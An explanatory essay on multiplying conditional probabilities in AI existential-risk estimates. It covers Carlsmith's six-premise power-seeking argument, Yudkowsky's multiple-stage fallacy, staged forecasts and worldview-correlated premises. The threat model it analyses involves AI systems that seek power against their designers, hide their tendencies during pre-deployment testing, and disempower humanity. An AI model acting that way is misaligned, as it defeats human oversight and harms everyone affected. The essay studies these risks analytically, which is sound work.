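# Correlated premises, the multiple-stage fallacy and worldview disagreement about AI risk

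## How AI risk is estimated by multiplying premises

AI risk researchers often want to estimate how likely advanced AI systems are to cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. They have no past cases to base an estimate on, so many of them split the argument for catastrophe into premises, which are claims that must all hold for the conclusion to follow. They then give each premise a probability and multiply the probabilities together.

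Critics of this method object that a person's answers to the separate premises may all come from one worldview, a set of general beliefs that shapes answers to many specific questions. If so, the product may be too low or too high. People who arrive at very different products may therefore disagree about particular premises, or about more general beliefs that affect their answers to all of them.

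### Credences and the chain rule

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Suppose that on a winter evening a parent has a credence of 20% that tomorrow's train will be late and 10% that the school will close. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that both happen, which is correct only if the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the parent's credence in the other. These claims are not independent, because snow could cause both. If the parent assumes that the train is late, snow becomes much more likely, and the credence that the school will close might rise from 10% to 40%. That 40% is a conditional probability, which is the probability of a claim on the assumption that certain other claims are true.

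The chain rule is the theorem that combines such figures. With the upright bar read as "given", it runs:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

For the parent this comes to 20% × 40% = 8%, four times the first answer. The order makes no difference. If the parent starts with the school instead, the same beliefs imply an 80% chance of a late train given a closed school, and 10% × 80% is again 8%. For a longer list of claims the rule extends in the obvious way:

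P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

The rule holds whether or not the claims are independent. Independence is the special case in which P(B | A) equals P(B). Multiplying is therefore valid, but the result will be wrong if someone uses 10% where the rule requires 40%.

### Carlsmith's argument

The best-known application of the chain rule to AI risk is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems with advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capabilities means that they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military or political strategy, and persuasion. Planning means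 that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Strategic awareness means that those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A language model that writes a business plan on request counts as a planner only if it does so to advance an objective of its own. The definition does not require superintelligence, or even human-level ability at every task.

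Carlsmith worries about APS systems because power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner whose objectives differ from what its designers intended would have a reason to acquire power and resist the people trying to stop it. He turns this into six premises about what will happen by 2070. The short labels in the table come from the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), who criticises the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The last column gives the running product of Carlsmith's 2021 figures.

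| Premise | In plain words | Credence, given all earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
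| 4. Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. The sixth premise depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining this, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Someone who expected AI systems to create a good future without humans in charge could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth.

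The first figure is based on forecasts of AI progress from around 2021. In one of them, a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 was more than 65%. Carlsmith invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. He gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised systems that don't plan strategically could do most of the valuable work.

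He is least sure about the third premise. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. But the premise compares two narrower tasks: building a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and building one that behaves badly in them but still looks worth deploying. Testing might expose most of the badly behaved systems before release, unless they hide their tendencies, and he does not know how common such deception would be.

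### Every figure after the first is conditional

Carlsmith makes each premise after the first conditional on all those before it. His 40% for the fifth premise, disempowerment, therefore assumes that the first four are true: people can build APS systems, they have strong incentives to do so, safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but tempting ones, and some of the dangerous ones have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. In that world, Carlsmith thinks, "things are looking dire", though humanity might still recover control. His figures imply an unconditional probability of about 5.4% that AI will disempower humanity by 2070 in scenarios that fit the argument. Using 5.4% in place of the 40% would count the first four premises twice and give a total of 0.7%.

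Carlsmith gives the fourth premise 65%. He says that serious failures after deployment become much more likely once he assumes premises 2 and 3, because together they imply that people are probably building dangerous systems that at least some of them will want to use. So he did try to raise the probabilities of later premises to reflect the earlier ones, but it is harder to tell whether he, or anyone else, raises them enough. He mentions this difficulty and refers to what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an outcome look improbable by listing many stages and multiplying probabilities that are too low.

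As a partial check, Carlsmith also divided the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He then asked what it would take to avoid the catastrophe. The catastrophe is conjunctive, meaning that it requires every premise to hold, so the failure of any one premise is enough to avoid it. On the three-premise version, the chance of avoiding it is 35% (APS systems never become feasible), plus 65% × 65% (they become feasible, but safe ones are not much harder to build), plus 65% × 35% × 80% (safe ones are much harder to build, but catastrophe does not follow), or about 95% in total. The versions agree, but this is weak evidence that the figures are right, because Carlsmith deliberately made them consistent. He doubts that the exercise does much to remove bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

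### What became of the 5%

The product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He excludes catastrophes that do not centre on power-seeking by AI systems, such as those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. He calls the figures unstable and reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

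In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the individual premises. Faster AI progress alone could hardly explain the increase, because the product would be only 7.9% if the first premise were certain and the other five figures stayed the same. The rest of the increase must come from the later premises or from scenarios that the six premises do not cover.

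Carlsmith (2023) announced a shorter version of the argument in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. It is less than half the length of the original and puts the risk at "greater than 10%". It was published as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) on the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority. The shorter version keeps all six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Thorstad omits these conditions when he restates the premises. The omission doesn't affect his paper, which challenges one idea behind the third and fourth premises and doesn't multiply probabilities. But a reader who assigned a probability to each premise as he words it and multiplied the results would repeat the parent's first mistake in the example of the train and the school.

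### Why split the risk up at all

Carlsmith gives six probabilities with reasons for each, mainly because a single overall probability, or a phrase like "significant risk", gives others very little to disagree with. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the premises in the *Alignment Newsletter* in December 2021. He did this without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, then decided that he had set the fourth premise too low and moved to about 4%. He attributed the remaining difference to his greater optimism about possible remedies. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report have since supplied their own figures. Later work also uses the premises as a reference point. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, includes a table that matches its own claims to them.

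The list of premises also helps to sort sceptics about AI risk by the premise they dispute. Thorstad describes some who doubt the first premise, that anyone will be able to build sufficiently powerful systems by 2070. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes several meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that many of them fall well short of catastrophe. Others deny the sixth premise, for instance because they think that creating additional people with good lives does not make the world better.

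Splitting the story into premises also shows how many separate things have to be true for it to happen. A vivid account of AI takeover can feel likely as a whole, and a reader who never lists the premises may not notice how many there are. Carlsmith had some of this concern about his own scenario, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". He does not think the dangers of multiplying are a reason to give up decomposition, because an argument stated in one or two premises can hide its conjunctive structure.

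People who use arguments this way are often looking for cruxes, which are claims that would change their minds about the main question if they changed their minds about the claims. Someone who shares all of Carlsmith's 2021 figures except the third, Alignment Difficulty, would get a total of 0.6% if she gave that premise 5% instead of 40%, and 12.8% if she were certain of it. That premise could well be a crux for her. The sixth premise matters much less as a reason for greater alarm, since being certain of it would only raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 5.4%.

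That calculation changes one figure and holds the other five fixed, but people's beliefs may not change that way. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of both the third and the fourth premise rely on a single idea, that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue power. Someone who gives up that idea has a reason to lower both figures. Carlsmith also tried low-end and then high-end estimates for the premises, and the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Drawing the figures at random from ranges narrowed the spread a bit, but he warned that this procedure misses some kinds of correlation. It can combine a low draw on one premise with a high draw on the next, whereas a person with a generally gloomy or cheerful outlook might lean the same way on all six.

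## What the multiple-stage fallacy is

Yudkowsky described the multiple-stage fallacy in a 2016 post. He argues that people can make almost any claim look improbable, even one that later turns out to be true, by listing enough stages and multiplying their probabilities. The blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes the post's central passage in a critical reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Another version appears in *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that Yudkowsky helped found.

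He thinks such low figures come from a mixture of three mistakes. People under-update, raising the probabilities of later stages too little when they suppose the earlier ones came true. They overlook other routes to the outcome, so they treat optional stages as required. They also prefer middling probabilities to ones near 0% or 100%, and multiplying enough middling probabilities gives a product close to zero.

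### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He thought Trump would have to survive six stages: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first two states to vote), winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. In an extract reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explains that he assumed a 50% chance of survival at each stage, which gives about a 1.6% chance of surviving all six.

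By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's figures gave him a 50% × 50% = 25% chance of surviving the last two. Prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, gave him 75%. According to Arbital, that corresponds to something like an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the party convention. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver had imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, when he should have imagined a Trump who had already come through the early contests.

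Silver's later estimates fit this diagnosis. By late January 2016, just before voting began, he had raised Trump's chances to 12% or 13%, according to Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016). Trump had survived two of the six stages by then. Silver's August figures implied about a 6% chance of surviving the remaining four, roughly half of what he estimated once Trump had actually reached that point.

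The comparison with the markets is a bit unfair to Silver, because traders in March knew not only that Trump had survived four stages, but also his margins and which rivals had dropped out. And one surprising result can't refute a 2% forecast. Arbital's entry accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance, and criticises only the 50% chance Silver gave Trump at each of the last two stages.

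Correcting only those two stages would not have been enough. If Silver had given them the markets' combined 75% and left the first four unchanged, his total would have been 4.7%. In a May 2016 article quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. He would have needed about 70% at each stage to reach that range. His figures for the early stages were therefore probably too low as well. Under-updating can't explain an error at the first stage, because no stage comes before it.

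Silver attributed his error to acting like a pundit instead of building a proper model. Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees about the missing model and adds that the data had long pointed towards Trump. If they are right, Silver might have given far too low a figure even without the six stages.

### Optional stages and middling probabilities

Silver's endgame stage was optional. It allowed for a fight at the party convention, but Trump won so many delegates beforehand that there was no fight. Removing this stage doubles Silver's estimate to 3.1%. In his original post, Yudkowsky did not think that treating an optional stage as required had mattered much to Silver's forecast, though he had often seen this mistake elsewhere. Carlsmith's second premise, Incentives, is optional in a similar way.

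Assigning middling probabilities can make the final estimate too low even when every stage is required. Ten stages at 80% each give a product of 11%, while ten stages at 98% each give 82%. Someone who is reluctant to go above 80% for any stage will therefore conclude that any ten-stage outcome is unlikely. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

A person can test herself for the multiple-stage fallacy by splitting a stage in two. If she gives the whole stage a 50% probability, the probabilities of its two halves should multiply to 50%, as they do when each is about 71%. If she gives each half 50% instead, her estimate for the whole stage falls to 25%, even though she has learned nothing new.

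According to Arbital, the danger is greatest for people who have read about overconfidence. They know that events people consider 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time, so they hesitate to assign such high probabilities even when the evidence supports them. Yudkowsky advises against multiplying stage probabilities at all. He calls it "a doomed methodology" and says he has never used it.

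### Is it really a fallacy?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule of probability is false. The rule is a theorem, so having many stages is not itself a mistake, and the error must lie in what people put into the rule. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky has identified a real problem, but that it is either treating optional stages as required or failing to properly imagine being in a world where the earlier stages have come true. Reluctance to give a stage a probability as high as 95% is also a problem with the inputs.

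Success at earlier stages can be evidence against success at later ones. Byrnes considers a team of AI developers who fix three problems in a row, each only after it appears. Their record makes it less likely that they will prevent a fourth, which is a bad sign if nobody could repair the damage afterwards.

Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy, which gave Kaufman a personal reason to reply. In the post, Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics would work by listing the ways it could fail and giving each a probability. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future technology can revive them.

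Kaufman answers that his figures were already conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, his estimate of the chance that the cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had also tried to update on the earlier steps. He thought it fairly unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would cost too much, because a world able to scan and simulate brains would probably have very cheap computers. He considered another route, physical revival without a simulation, and gave it a chance of less than 0.1%. He denies being a motivated sceptic. He says he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the total had passed a threshold he set in advance.

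He accepts part of the criticism, agreeing that it is very hard to fully imagine that several surprising things have happened, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. His first cryonics estimate also had so many categories for "other" failures that they totaled 75%. He corrected this in a later version, but Yudkowsky still objected.

### Bensinger and Carlsmith

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, made the same criticism of Carlsmith's report. This was his first guess at why his overall probability differed from Carlsmith's. He was more worried about a general habit of publishing estimates of AI risk that were too low.

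Carlsmith pointed to his appendix, which uses fewer premises, and repeated his view that an undivided argument can hide how many things have to be true. He admitted that the appendix could not deal with cases where the catastrophe happens even though a premise is false, but he doubted that these cases mattered much. Almost any takeover by power-seeking AI would involve the last three premises, and the first is fairly easy to satisfy. That leaves Incentives and Alignment Difficulty as the premises most likely to be optional, and he did not think scenarios without them made up more than about half of the risk.

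Even if scenarios in which some premise is false made up half the risk, the total would only double, from about 5% to about 10%. Carlsmith asked for scenarios that could plausibly account for more than two-thirds of the risk, which would at least triple his estimate, and said he had not yet heard any strong candidates. If he is right about this, optional premises can't explain why some people put the risk at 50% or more. He expected such people to disagree with his probabilities for the premises, and doubted that many would accept those probabilities and object only to multiplying them.

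### How well do staged forecasts do?

There is little evidence on whether staged forecasts are usually too low. Yudkowsky gave two examples, but only Silver's forecast can be checked, because nobody yet knows whether cryonics works. Kaufman asked his readers for more cases and received a few, including another cryonics estimate and the work of forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team. No systematic study seems to have compared staged forecasts with undivided ones on questions whose answers are now known.

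Kaufman's best evidence for the method comes from business. Companies often estimate how many people will buy something by multiplying the shares who pass each step, such as visiting a website and then starting an order. He says these estimates are imperfect but do much better than guessing the final figure directly. However, a company can measure how many people who reached one step went on to the next, so its data are already conditional, whereas Carlsmith had to imagine that the earlier premises were true and estimate each probability on that basis.

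Splitting a question into steps can also correct the opposite bias. A forecaster who joined the discussion with Bensinger and Carlsmith said that, in geopolitics, people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. After a clash between two countries, they may jump to a high probability of war. Asking what else would have to happen first brings the figure down. He had used the method, though never with more than about four steps.

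### A forecast for 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a more recent staged forecast that concerns AI directly. It was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This is a much higher standard than impressive progress or even an expensive superhuman system. They multiply ten factors. The last five concern possible disruptions, and the table combines them into one row.

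| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers develop the algorithms needed for AGI. | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do. | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one human. | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies can build cheap, good robots. | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously. | 46% | 1.1% |
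| No disruption, such as a war, a pandemic or regulation, delays AGI beyond 2043. | 38% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and made their probabilities conditional. They say their figure for chips and electricity would have been far lower than 46% if they had not assumed success with the earlier factors.

Their critics mostly object that the factors are not separate requirements. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a critic whom the authors call Paul compares the factors to five quantities that each have an even chance of being above average. If the quantities follow bell curves, their sum also has an even chance of being above its average, since a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Requiring all five to be above average would reduce the probability to 1 in 32, or about 3%. Similarly, very good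 algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and very capable AI could manage with mediocre robots.

The paper's defense is that it multiplied conditional probabilities. Paul answers that conditioning doesn't help, and he seems to be right. Conditioning gives the correct probability that all five quantities are above average, but the outcome doesn't require all five to be above average.

Another commenter noticed that the list includes events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up, such as an international race to build it. He added three such events and gave each a 5% chance of bringing about transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the date. That raised the total probability from 0.4% to about 14%. He granted that 5% might be too high if most such worlds would miss the date by decades, but even 1% each gives a total of about 3%. One of the authors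 agreed that including these events was reasonable and would make the estimate much higher.

As of October 2026, the forecast has 17 years left, so nobody can say whether it was right. Rapid progress since 2023 makes the 60% for algorithms look rather low. The 40% for learning speed is harder to judge. One of the main examples supporting it was self-driving cars, which in 2023 were learning to drive more slowly than human teenagers despite huge investment. Waymo, which operates driverless cars within limited areas, has since published safety data that its supporters consider strong. But its success does not refute the main point, that AI systems may need slow and expensive practice in the real world. The remaining factors depend on costs, robots and factories as well as better AI.

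The forecast can eventually be tested in the same way as Silver's. If the first two factors came true, its figures would imply a 1.7% chance that all the others would follow. If well-informed forecasters at that point put the chance at 20%, that would suggest that the forecast's later probabilities had not been raised enough to reflect the earlier factors coming true, or that some of the factors it treated as required were optional.

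### Under-updating and correlation

Of Yudkowsky's three mistakes, only under-updating requires the premises to depend on each other, as the late train and the closed school do. Someone betting on six independent coin tosses could still make the other two mistakes, by including a toss that doesn't affect the bet or by giving a middling probability to a heavily weighted coin. She couldn't under-update, because supposing that the first five tosses came up heads would give her no reason to change her probability for the sixth.

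Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made their figures conditional, but they may have failed to imagine one of the conditions fully and so updated too little. They gave a 30% chance that war would delay AGI beyond 2043, largely with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in mind, because much of the world's chip production is concentrated there. A critic pointed out that one of their earlier factors assumes an enormous expansion of chip production. Taiwan would probably matter much less after such an expansion. One of the authors called this a great criticism and said that they had perhaps relied too much on where companies make chips today.

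There is also some experimental evidence that people under-update. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) asked 60 Princeton students about Bill Clinton's results in closely contested states in the 1992 presidential election. One group of 20 saw whether Clinton had won or lost a state, then estimated the chance that he had the same result in another state. A second group only supposed the first result, and a control group estimated the chance for the second state without hearing about the first. The control group's average estimate was 51%. Supposing the first result raised the average only to 53%, while learning it raised the average to 64%. The students who learned the result were also more accurate.

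The same researchers ran two experiments with decks of cards, in which students estimated the colour on a card after learning or supposing which animal it showed, or the other way round. The average estimates of the two groups were nearly the same, although the students who only supposed were again less accurate. So supposing does not always produce lower figures than learning. The groups were also small, and none of the students were experienced forecasters. But Zhao and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the difference: people find it hard to imagine what they would think if they really believed something. The students had to suppose only one election result, whereas anyone who answers Carlsmith's question about disempowerment has to suppose four premises at once.

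## How a shared worldview can make the product too low

Under-updating causes the largest errors when one general belief affects every premise. Suppose someone knows that the jelly beans in a jar are all the same colour, and thinks red, green and blue are equally likely. The chance that the first six beans she takes out will all be blue is one in three, because if the first is blue, so are the others. Multiplying six one-in-three chances gives 1 in 729, or about 0.14%, which is too low because every probability after the first should be 100%, given that the earlier beans were blue.

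The colour of the beans is a single unobserved quantity that settles every draw. A model of someone's beliefs can represent their worldview in a similar way, as a single unobserved quantity, called a worldview variable, that affects the probabilities of many premises. For example, the person may be unsure whether societies usually bring dangerous technologies under control in time, and the answer would affect several premises about AI at once. But it would not settle them all, because even someone who is sure that societies usually fail to do this need not expect every premise to be true.

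### Six premises and two worldviews

Suppose someone is assessing an argument with six premises, and she gives an alarming worldview and a reassuring one a 50% chance each of being right. Each premise has a 90% chance of being true if the alarming worldview is right, and a 30% chance if the reassuring one is. Within each worldview the premises are independent, so if she knew which worldview was right, learning that one premise was true would not change her probabilities for the others. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of AI risk.

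Taken on its own, each premise has a probability of 50% × 90% + 50% × 30% = 60%. Multiplying six of these gives 4.7%. To get the correct answer, she can find the product within each worldview and then average the two products:

P(all six) = 50% × 0.9⁶ + 50% × 0.3⁶ = 50% × 53.1% + 50% × 0.07% = 26.6%

This is more than five times the first answer. Nearly all of it comes from the alarming worldview, under which the whole argument holds slightly more than half the time.

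The chain rule gives the same 26.6% if she uses the right conditional probabilities. Each premise is three times as likely under the alarming worldview as under the reassuring one. She should therefore triple the odds she gives the alarming worldview each time she supposes another premise true, by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in light of evidence. The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 3 to 1, 9 to 1 and 27 to 1 as she supposes the first three premises true, so her credence in that worldview rises from 50% to 75%, 90% and 96%.

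The probability of the next premise is an average of 90% and 30%, weighted by her new credences in the two worldviews. For the second premise this is 75% × 90% + 25% × 30% = 75%. For the third it is 90% × 90% + 10% × 30% = 84%. For the remaining premises it is 88%, 89% and 90%. The figures level off near 90% because she is by then almost certain of the alarming worldview, which gives each premise a 90% chance of being true.

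### Updating only halfway

Few people who know the chain rule would use 60% six times. A more realistic mistake is to raise the later figures by too little. The last two columns of the table show the result of moving each later figure only halfway from 60% to its correct value.

| Premise | Credence in the alarming worldview, given all earlier premises | Correct probability, given all earlier premises | Correct product so far | Halfway figure | Halfway product so far |
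|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 67.5% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% | 72% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33.2% | 74% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 29.6% | 75% | 16.1% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 26.6% | 75% | 12.0% |

Her total is 12%, less than half the correct answer, although none of her figures is more than 15 percentage points too low. Someone who checked them one at a time might not object to any of them. She multiplied the six conditional probabilities as the chain rule requires. The whole error comes from under-updating, because her figures for the later premises are lower than her beliefs about the two worldviews imply.

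The underestimate grows with the number of premises. Ignoring the worldviews gives 36% instead of 45% with two premises, and 0.6% instead of 17% with ten.

How much too low the product is also depends on how far apart the worldviews are. If the premises had probabilities of 70% and 50% under the two worldviews, instead of 90% and 30%, each would still have a 60% chance on its own, but the correct total would be only 6.7%. The worldviews may also agree on some premises. Carlsmith's first premise, that building APS systems will become possible and affordable, could be one of these, because many people who are relaxed about AI risk also expect rapid progress. If the first premise in the original example had a 60% chance under both worldviews, the correct total would fall from 26.6% to 17.8%. So a critic who wants to show that a product is far too low has to argue that the worldviews differ sharply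 on most of the premises, not just that the premises are connected.

Carlsmith's figures are already conditional, so nobody can correct them just by replacing a row of 60s. But errors of the same kind, each too small to notice on its own, could still change his total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of his four middle figures, from Incentives to Disempowerment, would double the total from 5.1% to 10.4%. This doesn't show that his figures are too low.

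### Why people under-update

The person in the example knows exactly what each worldview implies for every premise, but real people usually don't. Their general beliefs are more like habits of thought, which affect many of their answers without being stated in any of them. When people suppose that a specific claim is true, they add a fact to what they are considering but rarely change those habits.

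Several of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting his premises depend partly on the same belief, that societies respond well to danger. He thinks regulation, liability and fear of a backlash will make dangerous systems less attractive to deploy, which counts against Alignment Difficulty. Market pressure and regulation are also among his reasons for doubting Power-Seeking, the premise about a trillion dollars of damage. On Disempowerment, he thinks serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and he notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries like the United States.

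When Carlsmith reaches Disempowerment, he has to assume that this response has already fallen short at least once, since some systems have done a trillion dollars of damage despite it. A reader can easily imagine the damage and still trust governments and markets as much as before, because neither appears in the question. It is hard to tell whether Carlsmith himself lowered his trust in these institutions by the right amount.

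Other general beliefs could link the premises in the same way. Someone who thinks change often comes in sudden jumps may expect safety methods to stop working abruptly as AI systems improve, which supports Alignment Difficulty. She may also expect a system to gain power before anyone can react, which supports Disempowerment. Someone who thinks society is bad at resisting strong incentives has reason to raise her probabilities for both Incentives and Power-Seeking.

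Yudkowsky suggests that surprise makes the problem worse, because people don't realise how much they would revise their beliefs if something unexpected had really happened. The election experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large the shortfall can be. Clinton won both states or lost both in 60% of the pairs the researchers used. The students who only supposed the first result moved about a fifth of the way from the control group's average to that frequency. In the six-premise example, moving each later figure a fifth of the way to its correct value would give a product of about 7%. A fifth is not a general rule, though. In the card experiments, supposing produced no such shortfall in the average estimates.

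Examining one's own general beliefs might not be enough, because supposing that the premises are true should also change how much one trusts other people's judgment. People often estimate AI risk because others have much higher estimates than theirs. If someone in this position supposes that three premises she doubted are true, she is also supposing that those people were right three times when she was not. This is a reason to move towards their view on the fourth premise, even if she can't see their reasons for it.

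That kind of update feels unnatural, because a person can learn that a rival view predicts well without learning to think as its supporters do. Suppose a hiker ignores a farmer's warnings of rain on three clear mornings and gets soaked each time. When he warns her on the fourth morning, she should take a coat even though the sky looks clear to her. If she judged only by the sky, she would leave the coat at home again. Similarly, a forecaster who judges each premise only by her own understanding of AI will leave out the evidence that her understanding has been failing.

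How far she should move depends on how much the two sides disagreed about the premise beforehand. Supposing it true counts heavily in their favour if she gave it 30% and they gave it 90%, but hardly at all if she gave it 60% and they gave it 65%.

### What logical inductors add

A mathematical result about idealised reasoners supports this sort of deference. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies how to assign probabilities to mathematical and logical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A logical inductor is a procedure that sets these prices each day so that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

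One of their theorems concerns a fast rule that produces an endless list of provable statements, whose proofs may be extremely long. As the days pass, the inductor's price for that day's statement approaches $1, even when the proof is still far off. If the price kept dropping to 95 cents, a trader could keep buying shares and make at least five cents on each when the proof arrived.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy assessing the work of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced results without rigorous proofs. In the analogy, Hardy checks enough of the results to start trusting the later ones, including some whose proofs are beyond him.

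Another of their theorems covers supposition. If a logical inductor supposes that certain statements are true, its conditional probabilities behave like those of a logical inductor that has those statements as extra axioms. The two theorems can be combined. Take a fast rule that produces an endless list of statements which are consistent with the axioms and with each other, but need not be provable. Adding the whole list as axioms makes every statement on it trivially provable, so the theorem about provable statements applies. With ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on standing for the statements, and Pₙ for the inductor's probabilities on day n:

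Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ | ψ₁ and ψ₂ and … and ψₙ) → 1 as n grows

If the inductor supposes that a source has been right enough times, it becomes almost certain of the source's next statement, however unlikely that statement seemed beforehand. It doesn't need to know how the source works, just as the hiker doesn't need to know how the farmer predicts rain.

The result doesn't show how much six premises should change anyone's view. Garrabrant and colleagues put no limit on how long an inductor may take to recognise a pattern, and they prove that no computable formula could give such a limit for every provable statement. They also show that an inductor would still meet the definition if someone ruined its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting them all to zero on day 23. So a logical inductor could handle the first six statements on a list very badly. The theorem also requires an endless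 list produced by a fixed rule, whereas Carlsmith chose six premises to make one argument.

A simpler model shows how much can depend on initial trust. Suppose a person has a small credence that a source is always right, and otherwise treats each of its statements as a coin toss. Each statement she supposes true doubles the odds that the source is always right, so five of them multiply those odds by 32. If her initial credence in the source was 10%, she should give the sixth statement a probability of 89%. If it was 1%, she should give it 62%, and if it was 0.01%, only 50.2%. So only the direction of the update, not its size, carries over from the theorem to six premises.

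### Has a careful forecaster already updated?

A careful forecaster can reply that she has already done this. If her probabilities for the later premises include the correct update, a critic who raises them again is counting the connection between the premises twice. Carlsmith knew about the problem and listed it first among his possible biases.

His report also contains some evidence that he did update. In his three-premise version, which doesn't assume strong incentives, he gives Alignment Difficulty 35% instead of 40%, because he reasons that fewer dangerous systems would look attractive enough to deploy without such incentives. Combined with his 80% for Incentives, these figures imply that he would give Alignment Difficulty only 15% if incentives were weak. The two premises are therefore substantially connected in his estimates, but through a specific reason that he could state. Updating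 is harder when it involves general beliefs that nobody has stated.

Kaufman also made the figures in his cryonics estimate conditional, and the estimate shows how easy it is to miss an explanation that affects several stages. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post calculated that Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that the whole process of freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. The commenter argued that if it did go well, there would probably be some explanation, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. That would also make most of the later failures less likely, including the failure to develop revival technology. Kaufman would have had to think of such explanations and adjust each of roughly 30 probabilities to match. The commenter doubted that he had managed this, but did not claim that his total was badly wrong.

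A reader who can't tell whether a forecaster has updated enough can weigh both possibilities instead of simply accepting or rejecting her total. In *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) describes social pressure to simply accept an argument by Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that Carlsmith's method is biased. Sempere would prefer to give the argument some probability and include it in his calculations. For instance, a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that Carlsmith's four middle figures were right, and a 50% chance that each was ten percentage points too low, would arrive at about 8%.

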